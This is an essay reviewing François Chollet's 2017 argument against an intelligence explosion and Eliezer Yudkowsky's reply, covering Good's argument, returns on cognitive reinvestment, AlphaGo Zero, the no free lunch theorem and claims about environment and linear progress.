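# Is an intelligence explosion impossible? The 2017 exchange between François Chollet and his critics, and how it has aged

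## The idea of an intelligence explosion and the state of AI in 2017

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which artificial intelligence (AI) designs better AI, which designs still better AI, so that machine capability soon far exceeds the human level. The statistician I. J. Good described it in 1965. The philosopher David Chalmers noted in *The Singularity* (2010) that academics had mostly ignored the idea for decades, while people argued about it on internet forums and in popular books.

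In November 2017 François Chollet published an essay arguing that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Chollet worked at Google and had created Keras, a programming library for building neural networks (programs whose behavior depends on millions of numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusts). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered him almost line by line the next month in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). MIRI was previously called the Singularity Institute, and *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes its aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

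### Good's argument

Good made his case in one paragraph of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
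4. Those machines could do the same in their turn. (Good leaves this step for the reader to supply.)
5. Therefore, once one ultraintelligent machine exists, an intelligence explosion follows and leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good thought the conclusion unquestionable. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Yudkowsky and Chalmers both quote the passage without that proviso, but *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, includes it. Chollet and Yudkowsky were arguing about whether the explosion can happen at all, which is a separate problem from control.

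The problem lies in steps 3 and 4. A machine could be better than people at designing machines and still be unable to design anything better than itself. Chalmers has an answer for the first round. If people built the machine, and it is better than people at designing machines, then it can build something better than the best machine people can build, and therefore better than itself. This reasoning doesn't apply from the second round on, because people didn't build the designer. Each generation must then gain enough design skill from its extra intelligence to take another step of similar size. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial one in the argument.

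Chalmers also describes how an intelligence explosion could fail to happen. There might be a ceiling on intelligence, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. Returns might also diminish: a 10% gain in intelligence might yield only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine would then be smarter than its maker, as Good said, but intelligence would never rise more than about 21% above its starting level. So an explosion requires more than each machine being able to build a better one. It also depends on the size and timing of the steps. Chalmers sets a loose standard for timing, since his "soon" means within decades, and he excludes cases where a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention stops the process.

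Good's argument also assumes that intelligence can be compared across very different systems. Chalmers concedes that many researchers doubt this, so he offers a version that doesn't depend on it. This version starts with a narrower capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, since a better programmer may be able to write a program that programs better still. If that capacity explodes, any other ability that rises with it explodes too. Whether the abilities people care about do rise with it is a substantive question, and Chalmers finds it more plausible that the ability to do science does than that the ability to be happy does.

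### Seed AI and the returns on thinking

Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" in 1998 for a first AI able to start improving its own design. As Chollet described it, a seed AI becomes slightly better than humans at general problem-solving, starts designing better AIs, and soon surpasses humans by orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky accepted this description as more or less what he had meant.

This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, but people use the phrase for quite different things. Some mean any feedback from a system's capability to its own further improvement, which engineers already have when they use good computers to design better ones. Others mean accelerating feedback, where each gain makes the next one come faster. A seed AI would go further and run the loop without people doing any of the design work. Evidence for simple feedback is easy to find, but we can learn very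 little from it about fully autonomous self-improvement.

By 2017 Yudkowsky preferred to ask a broader question about what he called "capability gain", which is how the power of a cognitive system scales with more resources and further optimization. Self-improvement is only one source of such gains. A system can also become much more capable because its makers bought more chips or found a better algorithm. Yudkowsky's example was the recent rapid progress of Go-playing programs, which involved nothing he would even remotely call seed AI. Someone who showed that self-improving AI stalls would therefore still have to address rapid gains from other sources.

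His most careful treatment of the subject is *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), where he identifies the key issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment". This means how much thinking capacity an AI, or a population of AIs, gains each time it uses its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. Those improvements produce larger, faster or better-designed minds, which can then do more thinking to make further improvements.

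Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear pile to sustain a chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on December 2, 1942. Whether a pile's reaction grows depends on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces by causing fissions. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi's pile reached k = 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until he shut it down 28 minutes later.

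That pace was manageable only because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out late, when short-lived products of the fission break down, and the pile needed them to keep going. Counting only the prompt neutrons, which fission releases at once, k was 0.9946. If the prompt neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. So two loops with the same return per round can run at very different speeds, depending on how long a round takes. For AI, the analogous contrast is between a system that rewrites its own software and one that has to wait for somebody to build a new chip factory. Yudkowsky says explicitly that he is using the pile as a simple process to start from, not arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms aren't intelligent.

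He then sketches what different values of k would mean for AI:

- **k below 1, the "intelligence fizzle".** Most interesting problems require searching a space that grows exponentially, so an amount of work *w* might buy an improvement of only log(*w*). Reinvesting it gives log(*w* + log(*w*)), which is hardly any more. With *w* = 1,000 and logarithms to base 10, the first return is 3, the next is 3.0013, and the one after that is 3.0013 again to four decimal places. AI of this sort could exist and still change little.
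- **k slightly above 1, "intelligence combustion".** The world economy is already full of intelligent agents reinvesting their discoveries, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades. AIs would join that process and gradually speed it up. No single AI would contribute more than a sliver of the total.
- **Prompt k well above 1, the "intelligence explosion".** People have never been able to put the profits of farming, science or computing into bigger brains or faster neurons. An AI could make the equivalent investments in itself, and could do it quickly, so its growth should be far steeper than anything in human history.

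The case for an intelligence explosion rests partly on human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the previous comparable step, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each gain in intelligence is exponentially harder to achieve than the last. Yudkowsky warns in a footnote that this is "incredibly oversimplified", and it is indeed a big leap from what natural selection did with brains to what engineers or AIs could do with software. In 2013 he had no value of k for AI research, and he presented the shape of the return curve as an open problem.

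Yudkowsky attributed the middle view, with a caveat that he might have it wrong, to Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. The two had debated the matter in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). They mainly disagreed about whether one AI could pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the results to itself, and emerges able to dominate most industries. He thought the closest real example was the team of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who set out in the 1960s to build computer tools for building better tools. The team had brilliant ideas, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson thought this was because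 good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak. If a tool accounts for 5% of a team's performance, making it 50% better improves the team by 2.5%, probably too little to lead to the next improvement. If it accounts for half, the gain is 25%. He argued that an AI rewriting its own mind would be improving the part that accounts for most of its performance. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument assumes that AI progress comes mostly from thinking that one AI could do on its own, which Hanson disputed.

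### AlphaGo Zero

On October 18, 2017, a few weeks before Chollet's essay, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a new program for the board game Go. An earlier version, AlphaGo Lee, had first learned to imitate the moves of human experts, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo Zero used no human games. It started by playing at random and learned from games against itself, as Silver and Hassabis explained in *AlphaGo Zero* (2017).

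The method has two parts, a neural network and a search. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses these to explore how the game might continue, running 1,600 simulations per move in about 0.4 seconds, and it usually ends up preferring much stronger moves than the network would have picked unaided. The program plays a whole game against itself this way. Then comes training, which adjusts the network so that its first guesses come closer to what the search chose and its forecasts come closer to who actually won. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues write the quantity that training tries to make small as

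$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here *z* is the actual result (+1 or −1), *v* is the network's prediction of it, *π* is the search's move probabilities, and *p* is the network's. The last term discourages large weights *θ*. A better network makes the search stronger, the stronger search produces better games, and those games train a better network.

The first run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games of self-play. AlphaGo Zero surpassed AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. At 72 hours the two played a formal match under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match, and AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0. It ran on a single machine with 4 of Google's specialized chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48. The researchers also trained an identical network on human expert games. That network predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it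 within the first day of training. Human examples were not necessary in this case, and they may have limited how well the network trained on them could play.

AlphaGo Zero's training involved feedback, because better play led to better training games. But people designed its learning procedure, and the program could not change it. Their design choices greatly affected its strength. Silver and colleagues found that a newer type of network added more than 600 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, and that merging two separate networks into one added around 600 more. On that scale, a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. AlphaGo Zero is therefore excellent evidence that a machine can quickly surpass accumulated human knowledge in one domain, but only indirect evidence about machines that design better machines.

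Go also made learning easy in ways that few other problems do. The researchers gave AlphaGo Zero perfect knowledge of the rules, and so a perfect simulator. It could work out exactly what position any move would lead to, and could practice for as long as it had computing power. Every game also had an unambiguous winner, since the researchers used a version of Go scoring that gives a definite result even when a game stops before the players have settled who holds which territory. Apart from the rules, they built in little beyond the shape and symmetries of the board. A medical researcher can't calculate from a set of rules how a patient will respond to a new drug, and may wait years to find out. Silver and Hassabis hoped that similar techniques would work on "other structured problems", such as protein folding and the search for new materials. Yudkowsky drew a broader lesson from AlphaGo Zero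 and relied on it repeatedly in his reply to Chollet.

In 2017, the most impressive AI systems were specialized. A program that could beat any human at Go could do nothing else. Most of the evidence since then has come from large language models and reasoning models, which are much less specialized and became prominent only after the exchange. A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, mostly written by people. A reasoning model is a language model that has also learned to work through a problem at length before answering. It learns this through reinforcement learning, the broad family of trial-and-error methods that also produced AlphaGo Zero.

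## November 2017: Chollet's argument

Chollet published "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion" on Medium, and his website dates it to November 27, 2017. Yudkowsky quoted long passages of the essay in MIRI's reply, and most of the quotations below come from there.

Chollet thought civilization would eventually produce machines more intelligent than any single human, though over "timescales we can barely comprehend". A commenter in *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that Chollet had that July sketched a constantly learning system that could count as artificial general intelligence. But Chollet rejected the idea that such a machine would build a better one and start a runaway process of self-improvement.

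On his website he blames the idea on a "profound misunderstanding" of two things, the nature of intelligence and the behavior of systems that improve themselves. His case comes down to five claims, the first four about intelligence and the last about self-improvement:

1. The generality claim: there is no general intelligence, only skill at particular kinds of problem.
2. The situation claim: intelligence needs a fitting body, environment and culture, so improving the brain alone achieves little.
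3. The environment claim: our surroundings, not our brains, now limit what we can solve.
4. The civilization claim: civilization as a whole is the system that improves itself, and no single mind can replace it.
5. The linear-progress claim: bottlenecks and counter-reactions keep self-improving systems to linear or S-shaped progress.

### No general intelligence

Chollet treats intelligence as an algorithm for solving problems, and argues that no algorithm can be good at all of them. He cites the no free lunch theorem, a mathematical result that all search or learning methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Three coin flips, for example, can land in eight different sequences. Any rule that predicts the third flip from the first two is right for exactly four of them, because the third flip can go either way however the first two land. Random guessing also gets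 four right on average, so a rule can do better on some sequences only by doing worse on others.

Chollet concludes that intelligence "can only be understood with respect to a specific problem". Critics soon rejected this step, mainly because some problems arise more often than others in the real world.

He also argued from observation that intelligence is specialized. The AI systems of 2017 did narrow things such as playing Go or sorting images into 10,000 categories, and octopuses and humans are each good at being what they are. Put like that, the point is nearly empty. As a LessWrong commenter noted, a self-improving AI would by the same standard be specialized in the problem of being a self-improving AI, which is no reason to expect it to stop improving.

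Chollet put it better in a later interview on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*. He granted that every intelligent system has some generality, but described human generality as uneven. People start life with expectations about objects, time and goal-driven agents, and they pick up language easily. But they have little working memory, and they struggle to think even five or ten years ahead. He had also written in July 2017 that human cognition is capable of "extreme generalization", unlike the neural networks of the day. So he seems to accept that some minds are much more general than others, and to deny only that any mind is general without limit. This version is much easier to defend, but it leaves open how general a machine could be.

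### Brains, bodies and upbringing

If a brain suits only certain problems, it also needs surroundings that present those problems. Chollet asks whether a newly made human brain, put in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the ocean, would learn to use its eight limbs or survive more than a few days. He clearly doubts it, because a human brain has built-in assumptions about its body: hands that grab, a mouth that sucks, and eyes in a head that turns to follow things. In a passage that Mind Matters' *The "superintelligent AI myth"* (2018) quotes, he adds the linguist Noam Chomsky's argument that the human ability to develop language is innate.

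Chollet argues that culture matters in a similar way. He admits that evidence is scarce, but says that children who grow up in the wild become "effectively animals" and can no longer acquire language when they return to human company. One LessWrong commenter saw a contradiction, arguing that a brain that depends so heavily on upbringing can't have much built in. But Chollet's argument requires only that a brain need both the right wiring at birth and the right upbringing afterwards, and those two needs are compatible.

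He concludes that an agent's mind, body and environment have to develop together. In his view, tuning the brain alone cannot make the agent arbitrarily intelligent, just as speeding up the conveyor belt alone cannot raise a factory's output.

The octopus and the feral children don't support a conclusion this broad. At most, they show that a brain achieves nothing in completely the wrong setting. Let *b* be the quality of a brain and *e* the quality of everything around it. Capability might equal the smaller of the two, min(*b*, *e*), or their product, *b* × *e*. Either way, a brain with no suitable setting (*e* = 0) achieves nothing. But if *b* = 2 and *e* = 1, doubling *b* leaves the minimum at 1 and raises the product from 2 to 4. In his factory comparison, Chollet assumes something like the minimum, with the brain already ahead of its surroundings. He therefore needs separate evidence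 that surroundings hold people back today.

### People with very high IQs

He finds this evidence in people with exceptional IQs. He argues that if brains were the limit, these people would solve problems that everyone else had thought unsolvable and would "take over the world", but they don't.

Chollet accepts that a person with an IQ of 130 is far more likely to do well in life than a person with an IQ of 70, but he says there is no evidence that a person with 170 is more likely to make a great impact than a person with 130. He cites the psychologist Lewis Terman's study and a 2006 review by Strenze, which found a fairly weak link between IQ and socioeconomic success. Mind Matters' *Software pioneer says general superhuman artificial intelligence is very unlikely* (2018) quotes his examples. The physicist Richard Feynman reported an IQ of 126, and James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure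 of DNA, reported 124, in the same range as "legions of mediocre scientists". Roughly 50,000 living people have IQs of 170 or more, and Chollet asks how many will solve a problem even a tenth as significant as Watson's.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. If IQ scores follow a normal curve, people between 120 and 139 outnumber those at 170 or above by more than 10,000 to 1. Even if someone at 170 were a thousand times as likely to make a great discovery as someone in the lower range, most great discoveries would still come from people in the 120s and 130s.

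Chollet's own explanation is that circumstances limit what people can do with their intelligence. Ten thousand years ago, a child of great potential would have grown up with a single language of fewer than 5,000 words, no reading or writing, and few mental challenges. Conditions are better now, but he sees "no indication that our environmental opportunities currently outpace our cognitive potential". In the interview he argued that Albert Einstein achieved what he did because he was a genius who came across a big problem at the right time, and that he might otherwise have remained a patent clerk. Chollet suspects that many people alive today are just as gifted but go unrecognized because they never came across the right problem.

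He applies this to machines, arguing that an AI with a superhuman brain, living in a human body in the modern world, would probably become no more capable than a smart person. Otherwise, he says, people with very high IQs would already be achieving far more than everyone else.

### Civilization as the problem-solver

To explain how humans came to build computers, Chollet argues that most human intelligence sits outside brains, in books, computers, mathematics, science and the internet. A researcher who makes a breakthrough relies on colleagues, software, notes, mathematical notation and decades of other people's work. In *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Crivello quotes and disputes a passage in which Chollet compares the researcher's own contribution to "the work of a single transistor on a chip". In the interview, Chollet described science as a kind of superhuman problem-solving system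 that runs on a network of brains and these tools.

On this view civilization already improves itself, because it makes tools that help it make better tools. Eventually it may make an AI more intelligent than any one person. Could that AI then design a better one? Chollet says no, "no more than any of us can". His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Billions of human brains have existed, and none has designed an intelligence greater than itself.
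2. So a single human brain can't do it in a lifetime. Only civilization might, over a very long time.
3. A superhuman AI would still be one mind, and would depend on civilization just as people do.
4. Therefore it couldn't design a better AI on its own either.

This is a clever answer to Good, and to Chalmers's reason for thinking that a machine better than people at designing machines could improve on itself. That reasoning uses "people" to mean both individuals and the many people who build machines together, with tools that took centuries to develop. Good's definition only requires the machine to beat people one at a time, so a machine could be a better designer than every individual engineer and still be worse than the whole profession that produced it.

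The argument from billions of brains is much weaker. Nearly all of those people lived before there were computers, and very few of the rest ever tried to build AI. A LessWrong commenter objected that the same reasoning would prove that nobody will ever solve any problem that is still unsolved. Step 3 matters more. It is plausible if the environment claim is true, meaning that a superhuman brain in our surroundings would achieve about as much as a smart person. If a better brain would achieve much more, an AI might do in a year what takes a profession decades.

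The conclusion also applies only to a single mind. Crivello pointed out that once people had one such AI, they could make a million more, which they can't do with a brilliant human. In *Link (+ scattered notes): Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, aqsalose liked the idea that intelligence belongs to a whole society, but noted that a society more intelligent than any person could also be harmful.

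Chollet would probably accept much of this. He expected future AIs to contribute to civilization, and civilization to use them to build more capable AIs, so he did not object to feedback that runs through civilization. The remaining question is how fast a civilization with AIs could improve.

### Why progress would be linear

Chollet thinks we don't have to speculate about this, because we are surrounded by systems that are "recursively self-improving". He uses the term very loosely, to cover any feedback at all. Better manufacturing robots can make still better ones, a larger empire has more military power to expand further, and a richer investor has more money to invest. In practice, he says, such systems "tend to display linear or sigmoidal improvement". A sigmoidal, or S-shaped, curve rises steeply for a while and then levels off.

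Chollet also used software as an example. The numbers of developers and transistors had both grown exponentially for decades, but he judged that computers in 2017 were "only incrementally more useful to us" than in 2012, 2002 or 1992. That judgment is subjective and depends heavily on the scale used. If each doubling of computing power adds the same amount of usefulness, exponential growth in computing power produces only linear growth in usefulness.

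The model he rejects is

$$X(t+1) = a\,X(t), \qquad a > 1$$

Here *X*(*t*) is the system's capability at step *t*. Each step multiplies it by the same factor *a*, so *X*(*t*) = *a*ᵗ*X*(0). If *a* = 1.1, a gain of 10% per step, capability grows about 117-fold in 50 steps. If each step instead added a tenth of the *original* level, it would grow only 6-fold. Chollet argues that "no complex real-world system" follows the equation, because a real system has other parts and a world around it. Elsewhere in the essay he writes that exponential progress meets "exponential friction".

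Some of this friction comes from bottlenecks. In the interview, Chollet imagined a device that measures its own acceleration and uses an engine to accelerate further in proportion. It wouldn't reach infinite speed, because air resistance would hold it at some top speed. Without air, something else would limit it, perhaps the speed of light.

In research, one such bottleneck is communication. Among *n* researchers there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who might need to talk, so a group that grows from 10 people to 100 goes from 45 pairs to 4,950. Newcomers also have more to learn before they can contribute, fields get narrower, and the remaining experiments are more expensive because earlier researchers already ran the easy ones. Chollet expected similar trouble inside a single mind: "a brain with smarter parts will have more trouble coordinating them".

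The rest of the friction comes from counter-reactions. When a system starts to improve itself, "antagonistic processes" arise and "squash it". A growing empire, for example, gives its neighbors more and more reason to unite against it. A company whose AI was pulling ahead might likewise provoke its rivals or its government.

Chollet's main example is science, because he considers it possibly the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI. Scientific discoveries lead to computers and the internet, which speed up science. He had already argued in 2012, in "The Singularity Is Not Coming", that scientific progress was linear even though the resources going into it grew exponentially. In 2017 he wrote that physics had advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, and that mathematics was not moving significantly faster than in 1920. His claim about growth can be checked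 against data.

In the interview he offered a further explanation for the linear trend. He thinks research effort adjusts to keep progress roughly steady, partly because the research community expects steady progress. When people invest less and progress slows, easy discoveries become available and somebody steps in to make them. But then the trend would depend partly on how much research effort society is willing to fund. If AI suddenly made that effort very cheap, there would be little reason to expect progress to stay steady.

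Linear progress can also be fast. A system that gained one human's worth of capability every month would be progressing linearly, but it would gain 60 humans' worth in five years. To rule out an intelligence explosion, Chollet must also show that the line won't get much steeper once superhuman AI arrives. He predicted that the first superhuman AI will be just another step on a "visibly linear ladder of progress" (quoted in Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, *AI Risk Skepticism*, 2023). Applying his environment claim to AI research, he argued that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process", so better brains wouldn't change the pace much.

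### Impossible or implausible

Chollet's case therefore depends most on the environment claim. The generality claim matters much less, because the octopus body, the feral children and the argument about IQ make sense without the no free lunch theorem. But if the environment claim is false, and a better mind could get far more out of the same books, computers and laboratories, then the lives of human geniuses and the past pace of human science would be weak evidence about what an AI could do.

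Even if all five claims are roughly right, they don't show that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Most of Chollet's evidence concerns what self-improving systems usually do and what individuals have so far failed to do. It could justify the conclusion that AI will improve more slowly than its thinking speed alone would suggest, because it will have to wait for experiments, equipment and other people. If the civilization claim is right, one AI is also less likely to pull far ahead of everyone else, which is close to what Hanson had argued in 2008. Progress could still be fast, though, since a whole economy of AIs could speed up together. An S-shaped curve has a ceiling, but Chollet gives no good reason to put it near the human level, and progress that levelled off at a thousand times human ability would still have been an intelligence explosion.

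The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a similar complaint in *Quickies*. He found some valuable critiques in the essay but nothing close to establishing the impossibility claimed in its title, and computer science has a demanding standard for that word. Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, also objected to the title, though he agreed that intelligence alone seldom explains why a person had great influence.

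Chollet said in the interview that his argument was "not like a mathematical proof of anything" and that he wanted to question a dominant narrative. He also conceded that ability at one specific kind of task could probably grow explosively "to some extent". His website now lists the essay as "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion", and Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy cited it under that title in 2023.

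## December 2017: the replies on intelligence, environment and culture

Soon after publishing his essay, Chollet asked on Twitter whether opposition consisting only of "braindead arguments and insults" confirms that an author is right. Yudkowsky thought Chollet deserved a better reply and wrote one, which MIRI published on December 6, 2017.

Yudkowsky wanted to check whether Chollet's arguments were valid, and he said he wasn't trying to make the whole case for an intelligence explosion. He wrote that an invalid argument for a true conclusion is still a bad argument. So even if all of his replies succeed, an intelligence explosion could still be impossible for some reason that Chollet never gave.

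### The no free lunch theorem

Chollet wrote that we know "for a fact" that there is no general intelligence, and gave the no free lunch theorem as the reason. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proved the version about searching for good solutions.

Suppose there is a finite set *X* of possible solutions and a finite set *Y* of possible costs. A problem is a function *f* that gives every solution a cost. With ten solutions and two costs, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different problems. A search algorithm *a* tries one solution at a time, observes its cost, and uses what it has observed so far to pick a solution it hasn't tried. Let *d* be the list of costs it has observed after *m* tries. Then for any two algorithms *a*₁ and *a*₂,

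$$\sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_2)$$

where the sum runs over every possible problem. If all problems are equally likely, every algorithm has the same chance of producing any given list of costs, and therefore the same average score on any measure that depends only on those costs. This happens because the costs observed so far carry no information about the rest, so it makes no difference where the algorithm looks next. An algorithm that always heads for worse solutions does as well, on average, as one that heads for better ones.

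Chollet described the theorem correctly, but it applies only to blind search, in which an algorithm can learn about a problem only by trying solutions. Wolpert and Macready exclude methods that use knowledge of a problem's structure. An engineer who reads a program's code to find out why it is slow is using such knowledge, and much of AI design is similar.

It also matters a great deal that the average covers all possible problems. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* shows that all algorithms tie on a set of equally likely problems exactly when every way of shuffling a problem's costs among its solutions gives another problem in the set. A set of realistic landscapes would fail this condition, because randomly shuffling the heights of the points on a map produces spikes and pits unlike any real landscape. Igel and Toussaint judge that the kinds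 of problem people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy the condition.

Aaronson called the theorem trivial, since it only says that nobody can beat brute force on random problems, and wrote that using it to claim anything useful about the limits of AI "is not a promising sign". In the LessWrong thread, *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, one commenter defended Chollet by pointing out that most conceivable problems can be solved only by trying everything, so human minds must be specialized in the rare exceptions. That is true, but the exceptions include nearly every problem that people care about. Another commenter replied that a superintelligent machine would only need to outperform people in this universe, and that it wouldn't matter if it were as helpless as they are in a completely random one.

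### Laplace's rule and more general predictors

Yudkowsky explained the same point with coin flips. Suppose a coin has some fixed chance *θ* of landing heads, and you start out thinking that every value of *θ* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the chance that the next flip is heads is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 \theta^{M+1}(1-\theta)^N\,d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^{M}(1-\theta)^N\,d\theta} = \frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

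The integrals weight each value of *θ* by how well it accounts for the flips so far. The result is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives heads a probability of 1/2 before any flips, 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and 151/227, or about two thirds, after 150 heads and 75 tails.

Somebody who instead starts by assuming that every *sequence* of flips is equally likely can never learn anything from the flips. After a thousand heads in a row, they still put the chance of another head at one half, because they consider a thousand heads followed by a tail as likely as a thousand and one heads. The no free lunch theorem relies on this assumption of equal likelihood.

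Yudkowsky then compared four predictors of increasing generality. The least general always gives heads a probability of 0.73. Laplace's rule estimates how often heads comes up from the flips so far. A person can also spot a pattern such as HTTHTT. The most general is Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that considers every computer program that could have produced the sequence so far, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Nobody could run it, because it would need unlimited computing power.

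Suppose each predictor always guesses the side it considers more likely. In the long run, it gets this share of flips right:

| Predictor | Coin with 73% heads | Coin with 7% heads | HTTHTT… | Binary digits of π | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.73 | 73% | 7% | 33% | about 50% | 50% |
| Laplace's rule | 73% | 93% | 67% | about 50% | 50% |
| A person | 73% | 93% | nearly 100% | about 50% | 50% |
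| Solomonoff induction | 73% | 93% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 50% |

The digits of π stand for any sequence that a short program can produce but most people wouldn't recognize. Each predictor does at least as well as the one above it in every column, and the more general ones do no worse than the others on the fair coin in the long run.

The theorem still holds, so Laplace's rule must predict some sequences badly. If you follow it and guess heads whenever the two sides are level, you will get every flip wrong on the easily predicted sequence THTHTH…. Over all possible sequences, the rule's failures exactly cancel its successes. But nearly all of those sequences have no pattern, and the real world is full of patterns. One method can therefore be much more general than another in the real world, so Chollet's inference from the theorem to "no general intelligence" fails.

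Yudkowsky's reply does assume that short programs can describe much of what we observe, though if that is wrong, it is as serious a problem for science as for AI. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, warns that showing the world isn't random doesn't tell you which algorithm to use, because the world's regularities also have to suit the algorithm. He imagines two scientists who test several learning methods on data they have held back. One then uses the method that did best, and the other uses the method that did worst. Averaged over all possible problems, the two do equally well, so the only reason to prefer the first scientist's approach is a belief about what the world is like.

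Later evidence supports him. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) measured the simplicity of real data by how much it can be compressed. At most 1 in 512 random strings can be shortened by ten bits or more, but real datasets usually compress far more than that. The researchers also trained neural networks designed for images on tables of data, such as advertising clicks and flight delays, rearranged as pictures. The networks learned to make useful predictions even though the pictures had no meaningful layout. Even randomly initialized language models assigned higher probability to simple sequences of numbers.

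So a single kind of learner can work in many unrelated fields. The generality claim still holds in a weaker form for how good that learner can become in any of them. Any mind will have built-in expectations, and it will learn slowly or badly where they are wrong.

### Bodies, upbringing and experience

The two sides disagreed less about the situation claim than Chollet suggested. Yudkowsky said he knew of no major technical writer in the field who thought problem-solving could happen without an environment. He argued that some minds work in a very wide range of environments. People did not evolve to live on the Moon, but they can function there because past experience is still a good guide to what will happen.

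He allowed that a human brain might fail to control an octopus's body. The part of the brain that controls movement might be like the predictor fixed at 0.73, unable to learn anything else. Or it might be like Laplace's rule with 72 heads and 26 tails already counted, which also starts at 0.73 but changes with evidence. If the coin lands heads 7% of the time, a thousand flips bring that estimate down to about 0.13, and ten thousand bring it to about 0.077. Strong innate expectations of the second kind slow learning but don't prevent it.

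Yudkowsky thought it hardly mattered which description was right, because people have other ways to control an unfamiliar body. They could learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, much as they learn to drive cars and fly airplanes. They could also train a neural network to move the arms, using Chollet's own Keras. He thought this last case was closest to what a seed AI would do. A LessWrong commenter added that gene therapy had apparently let monkeys see extra colors after their brains had developed, which suggests that even biological brains can adapt to some changes in the body.

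He answered the point about feral children by comparing it to vision. The visual part of a child's brain doesn't develop properly in the dark, but light doesn't contain the instructions for seeing. Our ancestors always had light, so their genes came to rely on it. Children likewise almost always grow up among other people, so evolution had no reason to produce a mind that could develop without them. Feral children are therefore evidence of what human genes rely on, but very little evidence of what every possible mind needs. He added that engineers use steel frames and wheels, which evolution never produced in animals.

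Yudkowsky's main objection was that Chollet had shown only that a mind needs *some* experience, but reasoned as if it needed a lot. He argued that an AI might need three days to learn to use an octopus's body, which would hardly slow it down. The figure comes from AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed centuries of accumulated human knowledge of Go in three days of self-play. Yudkowsky doubted that even the most talented person, reinventing the game alone, could beat a professional of the lowest rank. He saw no strong reason why a future "AGI Zero" couldn't surpass the human grasp of reasoning and scientific investigation in the same way. He wrote that human civilization had also taught itself by "a certain sort of self-play", since "we didn't learn from aliens".

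This stretches the Go result too far. AlphaGo Zero had a perfect simulator, while the people who built civilization had to try things in the real world and wait for the results. Henrich (2023), an anthropologist at Harvard, gives the example in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* of traditional recipes in the Americas that add wood ash to corn meal. The ash releases niacin, a vitamin that prevents a disease called pellagra. The cooks told researchers that it was just their custom. People arrived at the practice over generations without understanding it. Henrich also notes that people learned about thermodynamics from early steam engines, and that engineers could use the theory to improve the engines only after that. A faster thinker might have needed fewer engines to learn the theory, but would probably still have needed some.

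Aaronson drew a more cautious lesson from the same result. He wrote that a decade earlier it had been far from obvious that known methods would work so well on so many problems with only faster computers and bigger datasets. He thought honesty required him to take AI risk more seriously, and he said he had no idea how many more human abilities machines would match with a few more orders of magnitude of processing power. He considered Chollet's certainty as unwarranted as the near-certainty of the futurist Ray Kurzweil on the other side.

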